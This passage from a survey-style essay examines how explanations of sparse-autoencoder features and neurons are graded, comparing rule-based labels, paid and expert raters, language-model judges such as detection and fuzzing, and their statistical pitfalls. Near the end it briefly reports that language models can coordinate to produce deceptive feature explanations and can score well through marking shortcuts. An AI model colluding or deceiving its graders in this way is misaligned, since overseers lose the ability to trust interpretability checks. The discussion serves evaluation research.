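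Some of these decisions are hard even for concepts that seem objective. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on French text and also on French names in other languages, and they remark that proving it responds only to French would require defining French. Many of their neurons for program code stop firing inside comments, which are in plain English. If the whole file is labelled as code, this is counted as an error. A rule still involves judgement, but it puts that judgement in writing, so a critic can change one line and rerun the test.

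For many concepts, nobody can write a fixed rule. Bricken and colleagues said that they had picked their four features because they were easy to analyse, and that a rule for text about fantasy games would be difficult. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues, a team that included many of the same people, gave up the method while working with a much larger model. They wrote that it "does not generalize to more abstract features", and had Claude 3 Opus grade texts against a rubric instead. One of their features fires on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Hardly anyone listing keywords for transit would have thought of wormholes, though a reader can see at once why they belong.

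### Writing the explanation as a program

A defender of rules can reply that if no rule can settle whether an explanation applies to a text, perhaps the explanation is too vague to be worth testing, and researchers should write it in a formal language from the start.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses Python programs to explain attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A language model receives a summary of where a head attends and writes programs meant to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. The researchers can then replace the head with a program and check whether the network still behaves the same way. They report accurate programs for a substantial fraction of heads in four models, the largest being Llama-3B. Nobody has to judge whether a text contains a concept. But a head matches tokens with other tokens, and a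 short program may describe that better than it describes a feature for flattery.

*Semantic Regexes* proposes a language for describing SAE features, with three basic parts. A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color". A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A field matches a whole category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". Writers can chain these together or restrict them to a context, so that "green" counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". The resulting descriptions were about as accurate as those in ordinary English, and more stable. Given different samples of a feature's examples, the method produced an identical description 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0 per cent for two methods that use English.

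People also coped well with the notation. In one study, 24 AI experts each read a description of a feature, in English or in the formal notation, then wrote phrases that should activate the feature and a near miss that shouldn't. They did at least as well with the formal description as with the English one on 9 of 12 features. For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", one reader of the English description wrote an evening time without the "p.m.", while every reader of the formal description included it.

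However, a program can't check most of this language. Symbols are easy to check, apart from details such as whether "fruit" also matches "Fruit". Fields and contexts require judgements, such as whether magenta is a colour or whether a passage is political, and in *Semantic Regexes* GPT-4o mini makes them. The notation makes clear how the parts of a description fit together, but the word inside a field is as vague as it is in English. For example, one feature fires on the names of famous musicians, but its description is just the field "musician", which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it strongly. Fields also become more common in the later layers of a model, so fixed rules can decide less there.

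A program could decide every label only if the language dropped fields and contexts. That would leave something close to the wildcard patterns of Gao and colleagues, who say their method can capture only very simple patterns. Python can express more, and a short program can count words or match brackets. But nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises flattery without calling a language model. If the program calls one, the language model is the labeller.

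## The case for human raters

Researchers write explanations such as "references to years" for people to read. If competent English speakers take that phrase to cover "two years before Facebook launched", then it does, and a rule that gives another answer is wrong. People can also recognise flattery, or see that wormholes belong with trains and ferries, without first writing a definition. On this view, rules and language models label texts well to the extent that their labels match a competent reader's.

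Even researchers who automate most of their grading tend to accept the case for human raters. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment of interpretability. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out that SAE training rewards technical properties, such as having few features active at once, which don't guarantee that people will understand the features. They studied SAEs for image models, where many papers report only the technical measures, without user studies.

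The argument depends heavily on the word "competent". Raters sometimes click the wrong box or don't know a word, so an answer isn't correct just because a rater gave it. Most of the effort in designing a human study goes into inferring from raters' clicks what a careful reader would have said.

### Who the raters are

The competent reader is often one of the paper's authors. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors looked together at 30 random features from each SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had five raters for 150 features from one language model and seven raters for 192 features from another, which works out to one rater per feature.

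Other teams recruit outsiders. *C²R* (2026) recruited three people at a university with high-school-level English, paid them the standard campus rate and had each make 450 predictions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used online crowdworkers. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of image features, two of the six raters were AI models, but the paper reports their scores separately.

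Some human raters look at a unit's activations and judge whether the unit has any clear meaning. Others read an explanation and predict whether the unit will fire on a text, and the unit's actual activation determines whether they are right. Fewer studies ask people directly whether an input contains a concept.

### Scoring features out of 14

To test whether SAE features are easier to understand than neurons, Bricken and colleagues had one of their team, Adam Jermyn, score a mixture of the two without knowing which was which. In earlier work, the team had looked mostly at the examples that activated a unit most strongly, but many neurons that seem to have one meaning in those examples have several at lower activations. So this time they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and scored each interval separately.

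The rater first forms an interpretation of the unit, based on the texts where it is active and the tokens it makes more likely to come next. The points are then as follows:

- up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the active tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well the predicted next tokens fit it
- 1 if some predicted tokens don't fit but their effects are clearly weaker
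- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation is

The maximum score is 14, because a rater can give the single point only when the predicted tokens fall short of full marks. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means he couldn't form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but called that cutoff very subjective.

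One person's taste can't easily explain a gap that large. But at most 5 of the 14 points depend on whether text fits the interpretation, so the total is weak evidence of how accurate the concept labels are. No step checks for texts that fit the interpretation but don't activate the unit, so the days-of-the-week neuron that missed "Thursday" could have scored well. The rater also wrote the interpretation himself, so he knew what he meant by it, but someone else might have read it differently.

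*Jumping Ahead* (2024) used a similar blinded design to compare three kinds of SAE. Five raters saw examples from each feature's full range of activations and found the three kinds about equally interpretable.

### Choosing between two texts

*SAEExplainer* includes a test in which annotators use explanations they did not write. An annotator sees an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, and says which text is more likely to activate the feature. One text activates it strongly and the other doesn't activate it at all. The researchers hid which method had produced each explanation and shuffled the features, the questions and the two texts. Three annotators judged 50 features each.

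| Source of the explanation | Mean correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| *SAEExplainer* | 43.67 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia | 31.00 |

Guessing would give a score of 25, so Neuronpedia's explanations helped readers only a little. The best method's explanations got them about three-quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. That method's lead over Claude is three questions in 50, which is small for a test with three annotators.

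The format spares annotators some difficult decisions. They don't have to decide whether "the nineties" counts as a year, only whether it fits the explanation better than the alternative does. The difficulty of the test depends on that alternative. The neuron explained as "year 2000 and 2001" fires only on "2000". If the inactive text contains "1998", an annotator will choose correctly and the test won't reveal the mistake in the explanation. If it contains "2001", the annotator can only guess, because both texts fit the explanation.

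### Why the top examples aren't enough

The most detailed work on paid raters uses images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label images for neurons in two image classifiers. Their statistical methods also apply to text, but their prices and error rates may not, since reading a passage takes longer than glancing at a photograph.

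Earlier crowd studies mostly showed people the images that activated a neuron most and asked whether the explanation fitted them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues showed that this measures only recall, because the score is the share of those images in which most raters see the concept, and nobody labels the other images. An explanation is therefore not penalized for being too broad, like "animal" for the pets unit. Even "a picture of something" would get full marks, as would "a piece of writing" for a language model. Using more raters, or better ones, wouldn't expose the problem, because they still wouldn't see the inputs that count against such explanations.

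Correlation does penalise them, but it requires a label for every input. Mechanical Turk cost the team $0.06 for a task of 15 images, or $0.004 per image. At that rate, three ratings for each image in their collection would have cost about $600 per explanation. Labelling a small random sample doesn't work either, because it will usually contain no examples of a rare concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the images using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text matches an image. An image is more likely to be sampled if the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate are both far from their averages, as when a lizard neuron fires on an image that SigLIP gives a high score for "lizard". Each sampled image is then weighted to correct for its chance of being chosen. In 2025 the team reported that this method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling. The published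 version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reports about 13 times fewer.

### Combining ratings that are often wrong

To measure how often the workers make mistakes, the team chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers label each of 300 images. The workers disagreed with the image collection's labels 13 per cent of the time. At that rate, most of the images marked as showing a rare concept would not show it. If 50 images in 50,000 showed a lizard, one worker labelling all 50,000 would correctly mark about 43 and wrongly mark about 6,500.

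The usual remedy is to collect several ratings per image and take the average or the majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a third method, based on Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which is an estimate, made before anyone has rated the image, of the probability that the concept is present. If each worker is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then

odds after the ratings = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes).

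When η is 0.13, each yes multiplies the odds that the image contains the concept by about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same factor. The prior can be the same low number for every image or SigLIP's estimate for each image. With SigLIP's estimates, the method was as accurate as the others at about a fifth of the cost. In the published version, the figure is about a third.

The final design in 2025 had two raters per image and 90 images per neuron. The team used it to grade 1,000 explanations from five methods for $720, or $0.72 each. They expected the estimated correlations to be off by around 12 per cent with SigLIP's prior and 16 per cent with the uniform one. By publication, they had moved to three raters and 180 images, at about $2.20 per explanation, and expected errors of around 20 and 25 per cent respectively. More ratings should reduce the error, so the first estimates were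 probably too optimistic.

### How much of the label is SigLIP's

Using SigLIP's estimate as the prior means that a machine's opinion becomes part of the human label. The formula shows how large a part. The team kept SigLIP's estimates between 0.001 and 0.999, and with two raters the resulting labels are:

| SigLIP's estimate | Both raters say yes | Raters split | Both raters say no |
|---|---|---|---|
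| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

When the two raters disagree, their votes cancel out and the label is SigLIP's estimate. If each rater is wrong 13 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on about 23 per cent of images. A confident enough estimate from SigLIP also outweighs both raters' votes combined.

Some scepticism is justified, because two mistaken yeses are more common than two correct ones for a concept found in one image in 1,000. But the formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If two people both call a salamander a lizard because they use the word loosely, their agreement is evidence of what people mean by "lizard", yet the formula treats it as a coincidence. An average would at least have recorded how many people read the word that way.

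SigLIP's role matters more because the best explanations in the study came from Linear Explanations, a method that uses SigLIP's labels to choose its explanations. In the published results for a vision transformer, one of the two classifiers, the method's mean correlation under the uniform prior was 0.102, against 0.093 for the runner-up, a difference well within the noise. Under SigLIP's prior, the scores were 0.245 and 0.157, a statistically significant difference. The prior may have removed noise that hid the better method's lead. It may also have rewarded explanations for sharing SigLIP's mistakes, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these effects apart.

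Some independent evidence supports the winner, Linear Explanations. It also came first on majority vote, where SigLIP helps to choose the images but not to label them. The team then used the explanations to look for neurons that detect new classes of image. For each class, they took the neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name and measured how well it picked out that class. Linear Explanations led on all three image collections, although on one of them it led by 0.727 to 0.726.

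### Cost, tiredness and bias

Bricken and colleagues said they used a small sample because their manual rating was labour-intensive. Crowdsourcing is much cheaper, but machine rating costs almost nothing. In *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. Combining human votes with SigLIP's prior worked best with a budget of 100 to 1,000 ratings, and human votes alone worked best above 1,000. At $0.004 a rating, collecting enough human ratings to do without a machine therefore costs more than $4 per explanation.

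At about $4 per neuron, human raters are affordable for comparing methods on a few hundred neurons. For the 34 million features in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, they would cost about $136 million. The thresholds also come from concepts that SigLIP handles well. For about half of the neurons in one classifier, it could detect the concept almost perfectly. Human raters would be worth paying for sooner on concepts that models handle badly.

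Tired raters make more mistakes, which lowers every method's score. Shuffling the items, as in *SAEExplainer*, keeps these mistakes from falling mainly on whichever method comes last. Short tasks may reduce fatigue less than expected. The Mechanical Turk tasks take about 15 seconds each, but workers earn five cents per task, which gives them a reason to do many in a row.

Authors tend to be careful raters. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that three of its authors agreed with one another far more than the crowd did. But authors may want a particular result, and they can make mistakes even when they are strict. Two authors who rated attention features required a clear pattern in all 20 of a feature's top examples as well as in weaker ones, yet still expected to have been overconfident about some features and to have missed the meaning of more abstract ones. Blinding addresses some of these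 problems. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the same 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. But blinding can't make authors read an explanation as outsiders would, and people who have seen hundreds of SAE features may guess what a vague phrase means.

### When raters don't know the subject

The Mechanical Turk workers had to select every image containing, for example, a ground beetle, and the instructions suggested an image search for anyone who didn't know what that was. At a second per image, few workers can have done the search. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that a crowd may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. If so, a method that correctly labels a neuron "ground beetle" could lose to one that labels it "insects".

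*Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that crowdworkers often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The crowdworkers gave features involved in grammatical agreement an average of 62.3 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 81.5 for features from a classifier of people's biographies. Some of that gap may come from the raters rather than the features. Untrained raters might do better when asked to label passages for "plural nouns" than when they have to notice the pattern themselves.

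The obvious way to decide which texts contain a concept is to ask people who know the subject. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 neurons from a medical search system, with one passage for each, and rated on a four-point scale whether the neuron would fire. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages. For the other three, the experts expected the neuron not to fire, but it did. The researchers drew these neurons from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts would probably do worse on typical ones.

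A general language model requires expert raters from many fields, while a medical search system requires them from only one. *SAEExplainer*, for example, lists features for PHP code that hashes passwords, the nuclear shell model and necklines in sewing patterns.

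## The case for language-model judges

A language model can attempt to label texts about password hashing, nuclear physics and sewing patterns, which no affordable panel of raters could do. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that having Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, judge 100 passages for each of 100,000 features would cost $588, or about 0.6 cents per feature. At that rate, the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would cost about $200,000, compared with $136 million for human raters at $4 per feature.

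Models can also handle abstract concepts and many languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Greek and Vietnamese, among other languages. To label such texts, a keyword rule would need the bridge's name in every script, and a human study would need readers of every language. But Puri and colleagues warn that a model may treat English as the default. It might mention the language when a feature responds to a concept only in German, but leave it out when a feature responds only in English. A judge working mostly with English passages would have little chance to notice that the English feature's explanation is too broad.

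A model gets the same written instructions for every passage and doesn't get tired. Anyone can read those instructions to see what the model had to decide, which is harder to find out for a human rater clicking through one image a second.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a predicted activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this detail is unnecessary, because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text and the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all. They therefore treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier and test it in two ways.

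Both tests use the same short explanation, which Llama 3.1 70B writes after seeing 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which the feature fires, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. In detection, the judge receives the explanation and five new, unmarked excerpts in random order, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. A 1 is correct if the feature fired on the excerpt, and a 0 is correct if it didn't. In their main comparisons, the researchers used 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength, and 100 that don't.

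Fuzzing works the same way, except that markers surround some tokens in each excerpt. In an activating excerpt, the feature fired on the marked tokens. The judge must return 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation.

Randomly assigned explanations gave a median score of 0.51 on both tests, about the same as guessing. The real explanations gave a median of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection in one typical run. The explanations clearly help, but the judge still gets about a quarter of the answers wrong.

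The prompts include solved examples, which influence what the judge counts as a match. In one, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

| Excerpt | Answer in detection | Answer in fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" | 1 | 1, with "tight end" marked |
| "LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington" | 0 | 0, with "defensive" and "to the" marked |
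| "tackle Byron Bell at tackle and guard Amini" | 1 | 1, with "line", "tackle" and "guard" marked |

Defensive end is a football position, like tackle or guard, yet the detection prompt gives a 0 to the excerpt about a defensive end. Another fuzzing example accepts the word "end" in "Defensive end". A judge that learned from these answers could reasonably conclude that defensive ends count in one test and not in the other. The detection prompt also ends with an instruction to return 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", which makes sense only for fuzzing, since detection marks no tokens. Using the same instructions for every passage ensures that the judge treats them all the same way, even when the instructions are flawed.

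Fuzzing is easier in one respect, because the marks show the judge which words to check. Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature whose explanation, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is needed" is marked, the judge can see that it fits. Without marks, the explanation is almost useless, because most English sentences contain such a verb. Another explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could distinguish a marked link from other marked text, but it couldn't tell which part of a link the feature fires on.

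Like simulation, both tests score slightly overbroad explanations too highly, because random excerpts rarely contain a near miss such as "2001". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest taking the non-activating excerpts from texts that activate similar features.

### A prediction that serves as a label

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a small version of detection as one of eight tests for comparing SAEs. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o mini writes an explanation. It then receives 14 shuffled passages: the two that activate the feature most, two sampled with probability proportional to their activation, and ten chosen at random. The model predicts which ones activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score.

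If none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers no will be right on 10 of the 14, for a score of 0.71. Recognising the two strongest passages raises that to 0.86. This leaves only a narrow range in which scores from different SAEs can differ. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell SAE designs apart with automated tests of this kind, and the high starting score may be one reason.

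The judge in *SAEBench* predicts whether the unit will fire, while Paulo and colleagues ask their judge whether a text has the feature that the explanation describes. The calculation uses either judge's answers as the concept vector, so a judge's mistake lowers the explanation's score, as it does in simulation.

But "Will the feature activate on this text?" and "Does this text contain the concept?" can have different right answers. A judge that accounts for absorption might correctly predict that the "starts with S" feature of Chanin and colleagues won't activate on "short", but the same judge would have to answer yes if asked whether "short" starts with S. The explanation "starts with S" would score better on the first question than on the second, although neither the explanation nor the feature has changed.

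Which question to ask the judge depends on the purpose of the explanation. Researchers who want to forecast what a unit will do should let the judge use everything it has learned about neural networks. But that knowledge makes it harder to test whether the explanation is true of the unit, because a capable judge can compensate for the explanation's mistakes.

### Where the middle rating goes

A yes-or-no question forces the judge to take a side on every borderline text. Puri and colleagues try to avoid this by having the judge rate each text 0, 1 or 2 and then discarding the 1s. For each feature, GPT-4o mini rates 500 texts, 50 with the strongest activations and the rest from lower ranges.

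The judge's instructions are to choose the lower rating when it is uncertain. A text that could be a 1 or a 2 should therefore get a 1 and be discarded. A text that could be a 0 or a 1 should get a 0 and stay in the test as a text without the concept, so if the unit fires on it, that counts against the explanation. Discarding the texts rated 1 therefore removes only some of the borderline cases, while others remain as clear negatives.

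The remaining texts go into two scores. For the first, which they call responsiveness, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen text rated 2 has a higher activation than a randomly chosen text rated 0. The score is

|2p − 1|,

which is 1 if the ratings separate the activations completely and 0 if they have nothing to do with them. The second score, purity, goes through the texts from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each text with the concept, it takes the share of texts up to that point that have the concept, and then it averages those shares.

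Suppose a unit has the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" and the test contains four texts.

| Text | Activation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "We drove across the Golden Gate Bridge" | 10 | 2 |
| "Traffic was heavy on the Bay Bridge" | 6 | 1 |
| "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" | 5 | 2 |
| "Preheat the oven for the pizza" | 0 | 0 |

Without the Bay Bridge text, both scores are 1. If the judge had rated that text 0, responsiveness would fall to 0.5 and purity to 0.83, because the unit fires more strongly on the Bay Bridge than on one of the sentences about the right bridge. Dropping the middle rating hides the kind of mistake a test should find.

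Many texts receive the middle rating of 1. In the comparison where GPT-4o rated more texts 1 than 2, the 1s made up 56 per cent of all the texts in which it found any trace of the concept. Models' ratings also differ most at this level. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the 0s and 79 per cent of the 2s, but on only 45 per cent of the 1s. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, up to 13,700 texts that GPT-4o would have discarded could therefore stay in the test. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, matched GPT-4o on 10 per cent of the 1s.

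Dropping doubtful texts is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a unit responds to clear examples of a concept. Puri and colleagues' test assumes that a concept is either present or absent, which they admit won't always hold. But much of the debate about what SAE features mean concerns the weaker activations, where related texts like the one about the Bay Bridge tend to appear.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

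The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself. To check whether it deserved its name, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 texts that activate it. They did the same for features that they named after brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. The rubric has four levels:

- 0 if the concept is "completely irrelevant throughout the context", allowing for how common it is on the internet in general
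- 1 if the concept comes up only away from the highlighted words, or the connection is vague
- 2 if the highlighted words have a loose connection with the concept, or the text just around them is about it
- 3 if the feature "cleanly identifies the activating text"

A rating scale is more informative than a yes or no, because texts that are merely associated with the bridge can get a separate rating. The strongest activations of all four features got high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

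Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they expected the judge to be more reliable on features with straightforward meanings. They also checked some of the ratings by hand. But ratings for a Golden Gate Bridge feature don't show how accurately the judge rates abstract concepts such as sarcasm or deception, which rules can't detect. They also applied the rubric to randomly selected features, which scored higher than randomly selected neurons, but those features have no simple names to check the judge's ratings against.

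The judge also sees only texts on which the feature fires, so the ratings measure recall but not precision. Templeton and colleagues said precision was harder to measure because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias. Their main check used the Wikipedia sentence in several languages, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example.

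A few weeks later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the same ratings to argue that the feature's name is misleading. Claude gives a rating of 0 to the median text that activates the feature. The post estimates that the name fits less than 10 per cent of the activations, a figure read by eye from the published graph. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", because water drowns people only in extreme circumstances.

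The post also gives a practical reason to care about weak activations. Suppose a company wants to shut down a model whenever its "code error" feature fires. If the feature fires weakly on many things that aren't code errors, the company will get constant false alarms. With a higher threshold, it would get fewer false alarms but miss some real errors.

The usual reply is that strong activations matter more. Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that rounding weak ones down to zero can make a feature more specific without making the SAE much less accurate. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested weighting each activation by its strength. If a feature had 100 activations of 10 on texts about the bridge and 900 activations of 0.5 on other texts, its name would fit 10 per cent of the activations by count but 69 per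 cent by weight. The same commenter conceded that removing the weak activations still makes the model's predictions somewhat worse, so they can't all be noise.

Both sides accept Claude's ratings but disagree about which activations the feature's name has to cover. "Fires strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a fair explanation. Using the feature as an alarm, though, would require someone to set a threshold for "strongly" and measure how many real cases fall below it. As an easy first step, the post proposes searching a corpus for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on them. A fixed rule would do better than a judge here, because matching an exact phrase requires no interpretation.

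### Machine-written explanations as the answer key

Some evaluations use no labelled texts and instead compare one explanation with another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several language models to explain SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. They used the explanations in Neuronpedia, which a language model had written, as the correct answers, or gold labels. A judge rated how similar each new explanation was to the gold one, in five steps from 0 to 1.

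The judge only compares explanations and never sees a text, so nobody has to decide at this stage which texts contain a concept. But the gold explanation already depends on such decisions, and any mistake in it carries over into the grading. If a feature fires on all four-digit numbers and the gold explanation is "years", a model that correctly answers "four-digit numbers" will lose points.

Li and colleagues also scored the explanations by simulation, which shows how far the two measures can differ. The following are some of their scores, multiplied by 100, on 1,550 features kept out of the training data.

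| Source of the explanation | Similarity to gold | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia (gold) | 100 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fully retrained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained by a lighter method | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, retrained | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Copied from the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |

Two of the retrained models predicted the features' activity better than the gold explanations they had learned from. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gold explanations. The lead is only about two points, but the simulator had learned from Neuronpedia's explanations, which if anything should have helped the gold ones. The model with the highest similarity had a lower simulation score than both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead in similarity is too small to be meaningful, but its deficit in simulation is statistically significant.

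Similarity to the gold explanations can separate good explainers from bad ones, as the last row shows. It is also an easy way to get training examples. But among the best explainers, it measures how well a model imitates Neuronpedia, so an explanation that corrects a gold one will score lower than one that copies it.

### Scoring well without reading the explanation

All of these protocols rely on the judge using the explanation. Chen tested this on fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. In almost all of the 1,001 runs, the judge was either Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. The judges' mean balanced accuracy was 0.838, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating excerpts and on the others.

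The activating excerpts in these runs are 17 tokens long, and in 91 per cent of them the feature's highest activation is on the ninth token, the middle one. That token therefore nearly always has a mark. In the non-activating excerpts, the software places the marks elsewhere. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token has a mark, and ignores both the text and the explanation, scored 0.979.

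This figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 on average and beat the judges in only about half the runs. But a second rule, which counts the marks and ignores their positions, scored 0.969. The software puts an average of 3.6 marks in a non-activating excerpt and 1.9 in an activating one.

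Both rules work because the marks differ between the two kinds of excerpt. If P₊ and P₋ are the probability distributions of the marks in activating and non-activating excerpts, the best balanced accuracy that any rule can get from the marks alone is

½ × (1 + TV(P₊, P₋)),

where TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The remedy is to copy the marks for each non-activating excerpt from an activating one. The distance would then be 0, and a rule that looked only at marks could do no better than 0.5. Chen worked this out mathematically but did not build such a test. *SAEBench* avoids the problem because its judge sees no marks.

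The marks offered a shortcut, but the judges didn't exploit it fully, or they would have scored well above 0.838. Chen looked for excerpts where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and found 16 for each of three judges. Two of the judges followed the rule in two cases each, and the third in one. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judges weren't relying on the middle token. The evidence is less clear on whether they used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks works well, which might mean that they noticed the count, or just that those features are easier for everyone.

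A stronger test is to give the judge the wrong explanation. Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the feature's highest activation could fall anywhere in the passage, and used simulation instead of fuzzing. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its predictions had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 features when it was given the real explanations, and 0.013 when the explanations were swapped between features. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the swapped ones. Only the explanations had changed, so these judges must have been using them.

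This result doesn't show that the judges applied the concepts correctly. A judge that took "years" to mean any number would still do far better with the right explanation than with one about pizza. The result also doesn't validate the stored fuzzing scores, which came from a different task and other judges. Counting marks gets 0.969, which makes a score of 0.838 less impressive, so Chen recommends always reporting the judge's score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

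The risk is greater for models trained specifically as judges. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature. Its mean correlation on new features was 0.526, but an identical network given no explanations reached 0.438, 83 per cent of that. On ordinary web text, the first network's score fell to 0.193. Jev's scores were also higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on web text, at 0.478 for the same 49 features, though the features ranked in a broadly similar order on both.

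### One model as both explainer and judge

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both to write their explanations and to judge them, and *SAEBench* uses GPT-4o mini for both. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "self-referential" in *DECODE*. They worry that nobody will notice a model's errors when it grades its own kind of work, and they cite earlier findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive explanations of features.

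Even without deception, two copies of a model may interpret a phrase in a way that people don't. Suppose a feature fires on sentences with semicolons, and the model describes it as "formal tone". A second copy, which also associates semicolons with formality, could predict the feature's activity quite well. A person who read "formal tone" would look for polite or official language and do much worse. The high score would be evidence that one copy can use the other's explanation, but the explanation was supposed to inform people.

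The grading is only partly circular, because the unit's activations come from a different network and the judge doesn't see them. Two copies of a model can't make a bad explanation score well just by agreeing that it is good, because they also have to predict correctly where the unit fires. This protection depends on keeping the test excerpts from the explainer, but Chen found that in the current version of the software that Paulo and colleagues released, the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test excerpts for each feature. There is no such protection when a judge only compares explanations with gold ones.

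The available evidence doesn't point to strong favouritism. When Paulo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the same explanations as Llama, the scores had similar distributions on both detection and fuzzing. Explanations written by Llama, by Claude and by a person also scored about the same. If Llama's explanations relied on wording that only Llama could interpret, they should have scored higher than the others. However, two judges can produce similar distributions of scores and still disagree about individual texts. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same web text, so Llama and Claude could share an odd association with semicolons. Replacing one model with the other wouldn't reveal that, but a human reader might notice it.

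*DECODE* returns some of the judging to people. Kim and colleagues have three models explain each feature and score the explanations with three metrics, on the theory that agreement makes an explanation more trustworthy. They concede that the explainers may agree because they share biases. People therefore compare the explanations with texts that activate the feature, and decide whether the explanations are faithful, whether they miss a pattern in the wording or context, or whether the feature has no coherent pattern. The case study has 16,384 features, too many for people to check, so the system picks some for them to inspect, trains a classifier on their decisions and uses it to label the rest.

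## The case for writing the test texts or leaving the concept unnamed

Grading with fixed rules, human raters or most language-model judges uses existing texts, so every borderline passage, such as one about the Bay Bridge, needs a decision. One way to avoid these decisions is to have a model write new texts to fit the explanation, so that each text has a label before anyone reads it. Another is to leave out the explanation and ask only whether the passages that activate a unit have something in common.

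### The prompt as the label

Writing texts helps most with rare concepts. If a concept appears in one passage in a million, a labeller would have to read about 50 million passages to find 50 examples, whereas a model can write 50 straight away. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example using GPT-4o mini. The model also doesn't need a definition of the concept. Given "flattery", it can write something flattering, much as a person reading the explanation would imagine an example.

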